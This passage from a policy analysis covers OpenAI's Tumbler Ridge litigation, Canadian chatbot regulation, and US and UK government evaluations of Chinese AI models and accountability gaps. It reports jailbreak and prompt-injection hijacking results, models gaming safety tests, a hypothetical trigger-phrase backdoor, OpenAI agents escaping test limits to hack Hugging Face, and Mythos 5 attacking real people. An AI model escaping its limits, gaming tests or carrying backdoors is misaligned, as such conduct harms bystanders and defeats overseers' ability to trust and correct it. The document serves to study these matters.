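On September 21 the province and the local school district sued OpenAI and Altman in the federal court in San Francisco. They accuse both of negligence, selling a defective product, and aiding and abetting the shooting. They want compensation, including the cost of a new school, and an order to prevent a repetition. They claim that one phone call to the RCMP could have prevented the attack. No court has tested that claim, and it depends partly on what the police would have done with the information.

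*OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits* (Weichel, 2026) reports that OpenAI had already filed dozens of motions to dismiss the victims' cases, arguing that British Columbia's courts were a better place to hear them. An American court can decline a case if a foreign court is clearly better placed to decide it. OpenAI's argument has some force because the shooting happened in Canada, where the victims and police are. Canadian courts also cap damages for pain and suffering, which may make them more attractive to a defendant.

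According to *British Columbia Says OpenAI Shooting Suit Must Stay In US* (Capriel, 2026), the province replied that the most important evidence, the chat logs and OpenAI's internal review records, was in the United States. This is a strong practical argument because a Canadian judge might need American help to get those files. The province's attorney general, Niki Sharma, also hoped that suing in California, where many technology companies have their headquarters, would improve safety more widely.

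A Canadian province was therefore arguing against using its own courts, while OpenAI, an American company, wanted the case heard there. OpenAI took the opposite position in Ontario, where Canada's largest news organisations had sued it for copying their articles. It argued that the Ontario court lacked jurisdiction and that the United States was clearly the better forum. Ontario's Court of Appeal rejected both arguments, as Oyen Wiggs Green & Mutala's *Goliath v. Goliath* (2026) explains. OpenAI's two positions do not strictly contradict each other, because the right forum depends on the facts of each case, and OpenAI said most of the alleged copying had happened outside Ontario. But in both disputes, it preferred a different court from the one the plaintiffs had chosen.

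The court in San Francisco does not appear to have decided the question by early December, but on December 3 Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley ordered the release of most of the chat logs over OpenAI's objection. The company had cited the RCMP's investigation, British Columbia's privacy law and an American law on stored communications. Corley found that neither the RCMP nor the province had asked for secrecy, and that the province opposed it, according to CityNews' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026). She allowed the parties to black out advice on making weapons.

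The full complaints are due to become public on December 8, and the two sides must still agree on what to remove from the complete logs, according to Infobae's *Una jueza de California rechazó ocultar las conversaciones de ChatGPT* (2026). Canadians will probably learn more about the conversations from an American court than their AI minister learned from OpenAI in seven months.

### Facts first, then a law

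Solomon defended waiting for OpenAI's information, saying that the government had to "first see what's in there before we can regulate", and warned that hard cases make bad laws. A good argument for caution is that a stricter duty to report users would affect many people who mean no harm. Michael Geist, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, told BetaKit that people would be reluctant to have Google monitor and report on their emails, and that he saw little difference with chatbots. Amber Mac, a technology commentator, disagreed because companies design chatbots to be agreeable and persuasive. Users whom OpenAI might now report by mistake had no part in its talks with the ministers.

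The defence is weaker on how the government gathered the facts. The government depended on OpenAI for the information it needed to decide whether to regulate the company, so OpenAI could influence how quickly the government learned anything. Solomon's threats were also more explicit than those the US Treasury made to foreign banks. He said he had told OpenAI to "protect our children or the hammer comes down". Taylor Owen of McGill University, who advised the government on online safety, told Osman that using the threat of regulation to encourage companies to regulate themselves was the wrong approach, and that regulation was needed to make them comply.

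The institute had published no findings when the government introduced Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act, in June. The bill would require chatbot companies to reduce the risk of harmful content and behaviour, and to be open about their thresholds for reporting crises, such as a user who intends to hurt someone, according to Canadian Heritage's *Government of Canada introduces legislation* (2026). The government's summary does not mention a common threshold, although Eby had asked for national rules on when companies must call the police.

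A new Digital Safety Commission could inspect companies and fine them up to C$10 million or 3 percent of their worldwide revenue, whichever is greater, according to Western Standard's *Liberals table bill banning social media accounts for children under 16*. These powers would replace some informal pressure with formal oversight. A fine of that size would give OpenAI a strong reason to answer the commission's questions, even though it is based outside Canada.

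The bill had not advanced beyond its introduction by July, according to Parliament of Canada's *Safe Social Media Act* (2026), and it does not appear to have become law since. The government expects setting up the regulator to take 18 months, according to Narcity's *AI safety advocates say bill a good 'first step' on regulation*. Even if Parliament passed the bill at the end of 2026, the regulator would not be ready until mid-2028.

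## What can a government learn about a company that does not cooperate?

Canada's AI minister had to wait for OpenAI because the company held the records he wanted. But a government that only wants to know what a model can do may not need the company's help. Between September 2025 and September 2026, CAISI published six reports on models from three Chinese developers, apparently without help from any of them.

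### Testing from outside

If a developer has published a model's weights (its trained parameters), testers can download them and run the model on their own computers. The developer cannot watch the tests or cut them short, and any other laboratory with enough computing power can repeat them. If the developer offers the model only as an online service, testers can buy access like any other customer and see what users see, including any filters the developer has added. But the developer could close the account or change the model during the tests.

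Neither method reveals what happened inside the company. Testers cannot work out from billions of numbers exactly which texts a developer used for training, or whether it had the right to use them. They also cannot see the company's unreleased models, its records of past incidents, or how it guards its computers against thieves.

The developer also controls when a government can test its model. The Beijing company Z.ai announced its model GLM-5.3 in August 2026 but held back the weights for two weeks while it worked on safety, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Until then, only selected security partners could use the model. That month the White House told American developers that its voluntary testing scheme would not cover Chinese open-weight models, The Straits Times' *China’s open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say* reported.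 CAISI therefore usually has to test these models after their release, too late for its findings to change what the public gets. It finished testing Z.ai's previous model, GLM-5.2, 22 days after the weights came out.

### CAISI's reports on Chinese models

The first report, in September 2025, compared three models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1) with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4. CAISI used 19 benchmarks (fixed sets of test tasks). NIST, CAISI's parent agency, reported in *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* that the best American model solved over 20 percent more software and cyber tasks than the best DeepSeek model.

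The differences in security were much larger. CAISI tested whether malicious instructions hidden in material that an agent had to read would divert it from its user's task. Agents based on R1-0528, DeepSeek's most secure model, were 12 times more likely to follow the instructions than agents based on the American frontier models. When testers used a common jailbreak, R1-0528 complied with 94 percent of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models. DeepSeek's models also repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models, in a test that iHLS described as 190 questions on Chinese history and politics. CAISI concluded that DeepSeek's models lagged in performance, cost, security and adoption, and might pose a risk to developers, consumers and national security.

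In December 2025 CAISI reported that Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was only a modest improvement on DeepSeek V3.1. Kimi solved 56 percent of the tasks in one software benchmark, compared with 63 percent for GPT-5 and 67 percent for Opus 4. Its answers agreed with about 26 percent of the Chinese Communist Party's talking points in Chinese but only 7 percent in English, so an English-only test would have missed most of this agreement. CAISI's 2026 reports on DeepSeek V4 Pro, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 contain no political test.

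The May 2026 report put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the American frontier. To get this figure, CAISI (2026) borrowed a method from school testing called item response theory. Each model has an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and the chance that the model solves the task is

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

CAISI estimates the models' abilities and the tasks' difficulties that best fit all the results, then puts the abilities on a scale where a 400-point lead multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten. GPT-5.5 scored 1260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800, a 460-point difference that multiplies the odds by about 14. GPT-5.5 should therefore solve about 93 percent of the tasks that DeepSeek's model has an even chance of solving. DeepSeek's model performed about as well as GPT-5, which was eight months old. By DeepSeek's own figures, it matched Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were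 two months old.

GLM-5.2 did better on security than earlier models from other Chinese companies. According to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), none of 31 publicly available hijacking attacks worked on it. But its safeguards were uneven. It refused most cyber requests with an openly malicious purpose, but refused nothing in ten exercises that involved building working exploits. It also answered sensitive biological questions more often than the American models, though less often than other Chinese ones.

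CAISI and AISI tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 together in July 2026, before Moonshot published the weights. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the way the model was hosted limited them to a few cyber tests. In 41 exercises on building exploits, Kimi K3 never managed to run arbitrary code on the target, while the most capable models did so in 20 on average. On "The Last Ones", the simulated corporate network, it averaged 17 of 32 steps, against 28.5 for the best American models. But it completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. Mythos Preview had been the first model to complete it, in April 2026.

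The newest report, on GLM-5.3, came out on September 17. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) notes that CAISI called GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model yet. CAISI put the model around four months behind leading American systems, according to *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* in The Straits Times.

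### AISI's comparison of open and closed models

UK AISI published its own comparison, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, in July 2026. It gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short cyber tasks, from beginner to expert level, and then tested the models on longer simulated attacks. It estimated that open models trail leading closed models by four to seven months, based on the open models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro.

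| Chinese model | Tester | What it tested | Similar American model | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | CAISI | Overall ability | GPT-5 | 8 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | AISI | Short cyber tasks | Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI | Overall ability | GPT-5.2 | 6 months |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI | Cyber | Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | AISI | Short cyber tasks | Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
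| GLM-5.2 | AISI | "The Last Ones" | Opus 4.5 | Under 7 months |

On "The Last Ones", DeepSeek V4 Pro did worse than Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model that was seven months older and had never led the field in cyber, so its gap there was longer than AISI's headline range. AISI treated long simulations like this one as weaker evidence because it had fewer of them and could not tell whether a model got stuck for lack of hacking skill or lack of long-term planning.

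The open models were cheaper to run. One long attempt cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. An attacker could therefore make about 70 attempts with DeepSeek's model for the price of one with Opus, which makes a lower success rate less reassuring.

These gaps compare release dates, so they do not show how far apart the companies are. Developers in both countries may have better unreleased models. AISI also cautioned that its result does not predict whether open models will match the large jump in ability that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April.

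### Were the tests fair?

CAISI took some care to test the Chinese models fairly. It used the settings their developers recommended and checked its setup by reproducing some of the developers' published scores. For GLM-5.2's mathematics tests, CAISI used a prompt supplied by Z.ai, without which the scores would have been 5 to 10 percent lower. AISI admitted that it had probably underestimated the open models slightly, because it made no special effort to get their best performance.

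The treatment of safeguards is more questionable. For the GLM-5.2 report, CAISI switched off the American models' outer safeguards when it measured ability, as AISI does, and switched them back on when it measured safety. It therefore tested the American models in whichever configuration suited each test, although the public could not get both at once. CAISI ran the Chinese models without added filters and did not test Z.ai's or DeepSeek's online services, where it acknowledged that the safety results might differ. This is a sensible test for a business that plans to run GLM-5.2 itself, but it is less useful for judging the risk to someone who uses Z.ai's own service.

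The choice of tasks also affects the gap. In the report on DeepSeek V4 Pro, CAISI gave five subjects equal weight, but tested abstract reasoning and cyber with only one benchmark each. The model did badly on both, though it beat Opus 4.6 on all three mathematics benchmarks. CAISI left abstract reasoning out of the GLM-5.2 report two months later, so the gap may have shrunk from eight months to six partly because the tests were different.

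Cost is another example. The 2025 report concluded that DeepSeek's models cost more than comparable American ones, but it used only one American model for comparison, GPT-5 mini, which was 35 percent cheaper on average. In 2026 CAISI chose the comparison model by a stated rule, excluding American models that were much weaker or much more expensive per token. DeepSeek V4 Pro was cheaper than the chosen model on five of seven benchmarks.

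Other laboratories can repeat only some of this work. They can download the Chinese models, but they cannot easily get American ones with the safeguards off. CAISI also keeps some of its tasks private, because a model may have seen a public test during training and memorised the answers. In a separate test by Irregular, GLM-5.3 repeatedly reproduced code from memory after testers had told it not to. Private tasks reduce this problem, but outsiders must then trust CAISI's scoring. Results can differ even on a public benchmark. GLM-5.2 scored 21 percent on ExploitBench in CAISI's July 8 assessment and 24 percent in the joint report on Kimi K3. Models may also behave differently if they recognise a test, and Chow (2026), in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests*, reported that Chinese models had become much better at this within months.

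The reports on DeepSeek V4 Pro, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 do not mention showing the findings to the developers before publication or inviting a reply. Huawei executives, by contrast, sat on the board that criticised the company. The DeepSeek and GLM reports include the developers' own performance claims, so readers can at least see where CAISI disagreed. Neither the three developers nor the Chinese government appears to have answered CAISI in detail.

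### Can a promoter of American AI judge its rivals?

CAISI must both test models and defend American developers against foreign rules, and NIST calls it a key part of efforts to "secure and advance American leadership in AI". When the first DeepSeek report came out, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said "American AI dominates" and called reliance on foreign AI "dangerous and shortsighted", which is a political judgement that no benchmark could establish. Representative Darin LaHood hoped the report would win support for banning DeepSeek from government devices, according to Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025).

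The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* also questioned CAISI's numbers. It said that CAISI "likely has its own political agenda" and pointed out that an index from the private company Artificial Analysis showed a fairly steady gap between the two countries, whereas CAISI's chart showed a widening one.

In its defence, CAISI says it committed to the full set of benchmarks before seeing DeepSeek V4 Pro's results, so it could not have picked the ones where the model did badly. The commitment doesn't rule out bias in the original choice of benchmarks, but CAISI's later findings are some evidence against it. CAISI published DeepSeek's cost advantage and GLM-5.2's resistance to hijacking, neither of which helps American companies sell their models. It also estimated GLM-5.3's lag at four months, while *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat*, in Tom's Hardware, reports that the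 research group Epoch AI found a gap of six to seven months between GLM-5.3 and Claude Opus 5.5. The two estimates may cover different skills, but an agency determined to exaggerate the American lead would be unlikely to publish the smaller one. AISI's similar result for GLM-5.2 is further evidence against bias, though the two institutes work closely together.

On balance, CAISI's measurements deserve more trust than the press statements that accompany them. The same distinction helps in judging tests by competitors. Fasano and colleagues, who work for Anthropic, found that simple techniques got past the safeguards of the Chinese model GLM-5.3 between 64 and 100 percent of the time, while the same attacks failed against Claude models with safeguards. Anthropic benefits if customers believe this, but anyone with the necessary computers can download GLM-5.3 and check the results for that model.

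### From the model to the company

A test can support the claim that GLM-5.2 helps people build exploits, but it cannot show whether Z.ai knew this before release, ignored its own staff or acted on orders from Beijing. A model that repeats party narratives may do so because its developer trained it to, or because the developer trained it on text that censors had already filtered.

The dispute over distillation, or training one model on another's answers, shows how hard it is to learn from a model what its developer did. Researchers at the security company Graphistry suggested that GLM-5.2 might be an illegal distillation of GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026). Z.ai, which developed GLM-5.2, did not respond to Axios. Similar answers are a reason for suspicion, but two models can also answer alike because their developers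 trained them on much of the same public text.

American officials later made the accusation with more confidence, using other kinds of evidence. On September 8, the FBI, the National Security Agency and the US cybersecurity agency said that Chinese developers had extracted capabilities from American models, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026). In November, a joint report by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House committee on China cited federal investigations that had found proxy networks and fraudulent accounts. Investigators can look for those in American companies' records without running a Chinese model. Several leading Chinese developers deny that distillation explains their progress. Similarly, testing Kimi K3 could not have settled a White House official's accusation that Moonshot had illegally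 acquired Nvidia chips.

Even what a government can learn from the model itself is limited. The House committees warned that ordinary evaluations may miss differences in how Chinese models behave. For example, a developer could train a model to write insecure code only when the prompt contains a particular phrase, and a tester who never tried that phrase would miss the behavior. British analysts could not rule out a deliberate backdoor in Huawei's equipment even with access to the source code.

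Chinese testers could in principle learn more from the companies, but they publish little that outsiders can use. In July 2025, CAICT, a Chinese government research institute, released evaluations of 15 models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai and rated nine of them medium risk. Most of its reported results are anonymous, according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*.

Foreign governments may also find it harder to test future Chinese models. On October 16, 2026, China's commerce ministry proposed adding 40 technologies, many of them in AI, to its export control list, and required companies to register such exports in the meantime. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) notes it is unclear what counts as exporting an AI model. If publishing a model's weights counts, Beijing could stop a developer from releasing them, and foreign testers would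 have to rely on online services that the developer can block them from using.

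## Which accountability mechanisms are missing?

CAISI is accountable to the American government for its reports on Chinese models, but not to the developers it criticises. AISI is in much the same position towards American companies, although it works closely with them. A government that oversees companies usually has to explain itself to somebody at home. The gaps appear when its work affects people abroad, or when it acts without a statute, order or published agreement that anyone could hold it to.

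### Seven mechanisms and a border

*Accountability and Abuses of Power in World Politics* (Grant and Keohane, 2005) describes two models of who is entitled to judge a powerful body. The delegation model gives that right to those who entrusted the body with its power, and the participation model gives it to the people its power affects. These are largely the same people for a local tax office, but not for AISI. British voters, through Parliament and ministers, gave AISI its job, but its tests affect developers in California and users in many countries, and in July 2026 they affected a programmer on GitHub.

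The two scholars identify seven mechanisms of accountability in world politics. Applied to AISI, they look like this:

| Mechanism | Who judges, and the sanction | Who this is for AISI | Can people abroad use it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical | Superiors, who can end a career | Ministers and senior officials | No |
| Supervisory | A separate body that oversees the organisation | Parliament and its committees | Only by persuading a member |
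| Fiscal | Funders, who can cut the budget | The Treasury and Parliament | No |
| Legal | Courts, which can restrict or punish | British courts | In principle |
| Market | Investors and consumers, who can take their money away | Nobody, since AISI sells nothing | No |
| Peer | Similar organisations, which can stop cooperating | CAISI and other institutes | Only through an institute of their own |
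| Reputational | The public and peers, who can think less of it | Press, researchers, developers | Yes |

Hierarchical, supervisory, fiscal and legal accountability depend mainly on delegation, so they make AISI answerable to its own government. Peer and reputational accountability work across borders more easily. Grant and Keohane likewise find that powerful democracies in general answer consistently to outsiders only through these two mechanisms. Elections do not solve this, because a government that responds well to its own citizens may do so at foreigners' expense.

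A developer can also punish AISI by denying it access to the next model. Grant and Keohane would call this a negotiation constraint rather than accountability, because nobody has to judge AISI's conduct against a standard. The developer might refuse because the testers were careless or because their findings were accurate. The White House constrained AISI in the same way when it intervened in September 2026, without finding any fault in AISI's work.

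AISI and CAISI are well placed to spot each other's mistakes, but each needs the other's cooperation, which weakens peer accountability. Grant and Keohane warn that cooperation among officials in such networks can turn into collusion against outsiders.

### People abroad without a forum

In most democracies, administrative law requires agencies to give reasons, hear the people affected and submit to review. *The Emergence of Global Administrative Law* (Kingsbury, Krisch and Stewart, 2005) argues that regulation has spread across borders faster than these protections, leaving an "accountability deficit". The paper's argument covers decisions that national agencies make about matters abroad.

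Kingsbury and colleagues give the example of a United States ban on shrimp from countries that, in its judgment, did not adequately protect sea turtles. In 1998 the appeals body of the World Trade Organization (WTO) ruled against the way American officials had applied the ban, partly because they had given exporting countries no formal hearing, written reasons or appeal. The exporting countries could bring the case because they and the United States belonged to the WTO. No comparable treaty covers a request to test an AI model. Kingsbury and colleagues count national agencies as part of global administration when they operate with reference to an international regime, so a private arrangement between AISI and OpenAI may fall outside global administrative law.

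A government's accountability to its own voters and courts does little for outsiders, such as a Canadian user of an American model that British officials have helped to change. Many international lawyers see less of a problem because that accountability exists, and their argument is fair as it applies to British taxpayers. *Addressing Problems of Disregard in Global Regulatory Governance* (Stewart, 2014) uses "disregard" to mean regulators' neglect of affected outsiders. The word fits AISI's July incident, in which the institute meant no harm but had not told its agents to leave outsiders alone.

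Governments with small AI institutes have limited influence too. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) examined three joint tests by the international network of AI institutes. In a 2025 test of AI agents, Kenya's institute wrote tasks about fraud and translated data into Kiswahili, but there is no record that it ran any of the models, which was done by the institutes that led each exercise. Kenya could therefore influence the tasks, but it may not have been able to repeat the test if it doubted the results.

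### A remit that ministers can change

AISI has no founding statute. Its founding document, *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), is a policy paper that the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) presented to Parliament, which did not have to vote on it. Ministers have since changed the institute's name, scope and department. The technology secretary at the time announced the new name at a security conference in Munich and wrote to the chair of the Commons science committee about it ten days later (Kyle, 2025). By November 2026, the government's website listed AISI as part of the Cabinet Office.

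Ministers need some freedom to redirect a small institute in a fast-moving field. But without a statute, critics have little to measure AISI's conduct against. Even if they can argue that a test was unwise, they will struggle to show that AISI went beyond what Parliament had authorised.

Overseers can also use a written remit as an excuse for inaction. The central banks that oversaw SWIFT had a clear remit, financial stability, and cited it to explain why the American subpoenas were not their concern.

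### Terms and findings that can stay secret

In late 2023 the technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, told MPs that Britain had secured a "landmark agreement around pre-deployment testing", according to a UK Parliament transcript. The government does not appear to have published what each company agreed to do. It has published its later memoranda with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, as Narayan pointed out in March 2026, but not the working terms for tests.

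*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) reports that outside testers almost always work under confidential contracts negotiated individually with each developer. These contracts set what testers may examine and publish. Developers have good reasons to hide technical details, but to judge a report, readers need to know whether the contract lets the developer delay or edit it.

AISI also has no legal duty to publish its findings. In January 2026 a parliamentarian asked whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had given AISI access to their latest models before release. Narayan replied that the government gave no "running commentary" on such access, for commercial and security reasons, and that AISI aimed to publish results where possible. Narayan (2026) gave the same reply in March to a question about AISI's assessment of xAI's Grok. Yet in May Narayan praised AISI in Parliament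 for having engaged with all the frontier companies before they released their models, without giving MPs the details they would need to check this.

*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) notes that no rule requires AISI or the developer to tell Parliament or the public when a developer has refused. This became a practical problem in September, when people learned of the White House's request through a leak.

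The Freedom of Information Act 2000 fills part of the gap. It covers government departments, and therefore AISI, and anyone in the world may use it. In September 2024, someone asked about a conference that AISI was planning in San Francisco, and DSIT replied within a week. The reply, *Frontier AI Safety Framework Conference* (2024), explained how officials were choosing guests but withheld their names. Another request concerned the government's memorandum with OpenAI. IT Brief UK reported that the reply indicated no trials had taken place under the memorandum after seven months.

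Requests about the tests themselves would probably meet one of three exemptions:

- **Commercial interests.** In ICO's *Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT)* (2025), the Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces the Act, let the department withhold material about ministers' meetings with Amazon over an £8 billion investment.
- **National security.** The same regulator rejected a complaint about the department's use of this exemption in a case about the 2024 general election, ICO's *Department for Science, Innovation and Technology* (2025).
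- **Security bodies.** This exemption covers information that comes from or relates to the intelligence agencies, and the regulator reads "relates to" widely, according to The National Archives.

The exemption for security bodies could matter most. Officials must weigh the public interest in disclosure when they apply the commercial and national security exemptions, but not when they withhold information from a body such as GCHQ. Narayan has said that AISI works with the national security community. The National Cyber Security Centre, which helped AISI tighten its tests after July, is part of GCHQ.

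None of these rulings concerned AISI. A tribunal might well order the release of something such as a clause on who must contain a model during a test. But for now the Act is more effective at getting information about AISI's conferences than about its evaluations.

### What a court could review

Judicial review is also available in principle. English courts can review how a public body carries out public functions, even if no statute created it. In December 1986 the Court of Appeal held that it could review the Takeover Panel, which regulated company takeovers in the City of London without statutory power. AISI is an easier case because it is part of a government department. A foreign company can bring a claim if it has a sufficient interest in the matter, gets the court's permission and acts promptly, normally within three months.

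But if a request was voluntary or a test is already finished, a judge has no decision to cancel. The judge could declare that AISI had acted unlawfully, but English courts are reluctant to overrule technical judgements and do not award damages merely because an official broke public law. Nobody appears to have brought such a case over an AISI evaluation.

American law is less promising for a company such as DeepSeek. Federal courts generally review an agency's action only if it is final and has legal consequences. Tobacco companies challenged a 1993 Environmental Protection Agency report that said second-hand smoke causes cancer. A judge struck down much of the report in 1998, but an appeals court threw out that ruling in 2002 because the report did not oblige anyone to do anything. CAISI's reports impose no obligations either, even if they drive customers away.

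### Companies and bystanders

Overseers can get their facts wrong. Grant and Keohane describe Greenpeace's 1995 campaign against Shell's plan to dump the Brent Spar, an oil installation, in the North Sea. Greenpeace alleged that the installation contained 5,000 tons of oil. An independent certification body later broadly confirmed Shell's far lower estimate, but by then the campaign had badly damaged Shell's reputation. A government tester who misconfigures a model could do similar damage, and the mistake would carry more authority.

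Brundage and colleagues recommend giving companies a structured chance to correct factual errors without letting them influence the conclusions. AISI's partners get a similar chance, since AISI tells them about weaknesses so that they can fix them. The Chinese developers whose models CAISI tested do not appear to have had one. Under the Information Quality Act, a US law from 2000, they could ask CAISI's parent agency to correct a report, but only after publication, and US courts have declined to enforce the law.

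English law might give a criticised company more protection. In 1970 the Court of Appeal held that official inspectors investigating Pergamon Press, Robert Maxwell's publishing company, had to give the people they meant to criticise a fair chance to answer, even though their report would decide nothing by itself. The inspectors had statutory powers, so AISI could argue that the case does not apply to it.

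Bystanders have even less protection. A developer that agrees to a test consents only for itself, but the test may also affect people who never agreed to it. The clearest example is the GitHub maintainer whom Mythos 5 targeted. Another is the Instagram user whose clip Meta removed after a request from the London police. Meta's Oversight Board had no authority over the police.

Britain has an ombudsman for complaints about poor administration by government departments. Complaints must come through an MP, and people who live abroad can generally complain only about events that happened while they were in Britain or about rights that arose there. If the GitHub maintainer lives in another country, the ombudsman would probably have to turn them away. Grant and Keohane observe that there is no world ombudsman and no working international system for claiming damages.

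### Nobody has to act on a finding

A correct, public finding can still have no effect if nobody has to act on it. AISI cannot make a developer change a model or delay its release, which is why Rost rates it "failing" on what he calls corrigibility, the power to correct or stop an AI system. British ministers also have no duty to respond to AISI's findings. SWIFT's overseers were in the same position as AISI when they learned of the American subpoenas.

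In July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped the limits of a test and hacked Hugging Face, a website that hosts AI models and datasets. On September 4, Chi Onwurah, the chair of the Commons science committee, wrote to Narayan to ask what reporting requirements applied to such incidents and whether the companies' voluntary commitments were still enough (Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026).

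### The tester needs the next model

Even a tester with full access may not be independent. Adan and colleagues define independent evaluation as work in which testers can choose their methods, interpret the results and publish them without undue influence from the developer or whoever supplies their resources. The testers must also be able to repeat their tests and keep working over time. By this standard, AISI does well on money and staff, because taxpayers pay for both, but badly on access to models, which a developer or the White House can withdraw.

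This dependence may affect what testers write. Brundage and colleagues argue that outside assessors may feel an unspoken pressure to avoid findings or disclosures that could damage their relations with developers and so lose them access to future models. The paper describes outside assessors in general and does not accuse AISI of this. Several of its authors work for private testing organisations such as METR and Apollo Research, so they should know the pressure well. But its lead author's organisation promotes the kind of independent auditing the paper recommends, which gives it some interest in finding fault with current practice.

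Such pressure would be hard for outsiders to detect. A tester could soften a sentence, delay a report until public attention has shifted, or choose a test less likely to produce awkward results. AISI's published work offers some reassurance. Its October study found that Mythos 5 kept attacking a person despite having strong evidence that the person was real, a finding Anthropic is unlikely to have welcomed. But AISI decides what to publish, so outsiders cannot tell from its reports what it has left out.

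Money can create the same problem. Brundage and colleagues cite Enron, the American energy company that collapsed in an accounting scandal. It paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for audits and $27 million for consulting. AISI is publicly funded, but the UK government has other business with the companies. According to Narayan, by March 2026 Anthropic was developing an assistant for the government's website and OpenAI was working with the Ministry of Justice.

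Evaluators who depend on a company can still criticize it. The analysts who examined Huawei's equipment were on Huawei's payroll, yet they published the harshest findings in any of these cases. They had protections that AISI's staff lack, including a yearly outside audit of their independence. They also had less reason to fear losing access, because Huawei needed their work to keep selling in Britain.

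Officials may also be reluctant to offend a future employer. In early September 2026 Anthropic gave a global lobbying role to Matt Clifford, a former AI adviser to the prime minister. Clifford chaired the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which invests public money in research, much of it on AI. He planned to keep that post but stay out of any ARIA business involving Anthropic. In the letter, Onwurah called this "a clear conflict of interest" and asked how the government would stop him from passing on commercially valuable information, even by accident.

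Clifford resigned from ARIA within days. Liam Byrne, who chairs the Commons business committee, then wrote to the business secretary to ask what assessment the department had made before letting Clifford combine the two jobs, and whether it would be published (Business and Trade Committee, *Resignation of Matt Clifford as Chair of ARIA*, 2026). Byrne also complained that the department had not told the committee about the resignation directly.

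Neither letter suggests that Clifford influenced a test of Anthropic's models, and ARIA does not run such tests. But he had earlier ties to AISI. A 2024 freedom of information request asked what interests he had declared for his role with the institute and his work on a government review of AI policy. DSIT replied in *Declarations of interest for Matt Clifford and Saul Klein* (2024) that it had published his declaration that day and had no total for the conflicts it had identified in his work on the review. AISI's testers could face a similar conflict, since the companies they examine are also the most likely to want their skills.

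### Is AISI accountable enough already?

AISI does answer to British ministers, who control its budget and leadership, and to parliamentary committees, which can question it. Byrne's other letter of September 7 conveyed the Business and Trade Committee's complaint that its July request to meet AISI had gone unconfirmed for almost two months. Byrne told AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, that Parliament expected better from public institutions, gave him eight days to reply and copied in the minister. The delay was poor service but not a refusal, and de Zoete did write to a parliamentary committee that month about AISI's access to models.

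Rost rates AISI's accountability "adequate", meaning it substantially meets the requirements, with minor gaps. He credits its published evaluations, its free testing software (Inspect), and scrutiny by Parliament. On the same scale, he rates the US Food and Drug Administration's regulation of AI medical devices "strong" and AI developers' voluntary commitments "failing". Rost made all the ratings himself and warns that another analyst could reasonably disagree.

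Calling the arrangement "adequate" seems too favorable after September 2026. Rost himself notes that it assumes developers will cooperate and has no provision for one that refuses. The White House's request soon tested that assumption. Inspect also lets outsiders see how AISI tests models, but not which models it asked for or what it promised in return.

A better defence of informality is that it encourages candour. If a regulator can fine a company, the company's lawyers may check every document before handing it over. An engineer can more safely show a weakness to a tester who only wants it fixed. According to the law firm Burges Salmon, OpenAI gave AISI versions of its models trained to help without refusing, along with access to its safety monitor's reasoning. CAISI found flaws in ChatGPT Agent that let an attacker take control of a user's session about half the time, and OpenAI fixed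 them within one business day.

This is good evidence that informal testing can work quickly, but it does not show that a regulator would have learned less. Canada's ministers had no power to compel OpenAI either, and OpenAI was much less open with them because the records they wanted could help people suing it. How open a company is seems to depend more on what it expects to gain or lose than on whether the overseer has legal powers.

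More accountability can also do harm. Grant and Keohane expected the World Bank to avoid building large dams after fierce criticism of earlier ones, even where a dam would help people. Similarly, if every mishap led to a public inquiry, AISI might drop the dangerous tests it learns the most from.

### Five cases compared

The table scores the overseeing governments, not the companies. "Mandate" means that a law set out the overseer's task, and "partly" means that only a public policy or a general legal duty did. "Right of reply" means that the company had an established way to answer before the overseer reached or published its conclusions. "Remedy" means that a harmed outsider had an established way to get redress from the overseer. "Consequences" means that the overseer faced consequences for how it did its work. The SWIFT row covers the years before Belgium's 2025 law.

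| Case | Mandate | Published terms | Published findings | Right of reply | Third-party remedy | Consequences |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain and Huawei | Partly | Partly | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
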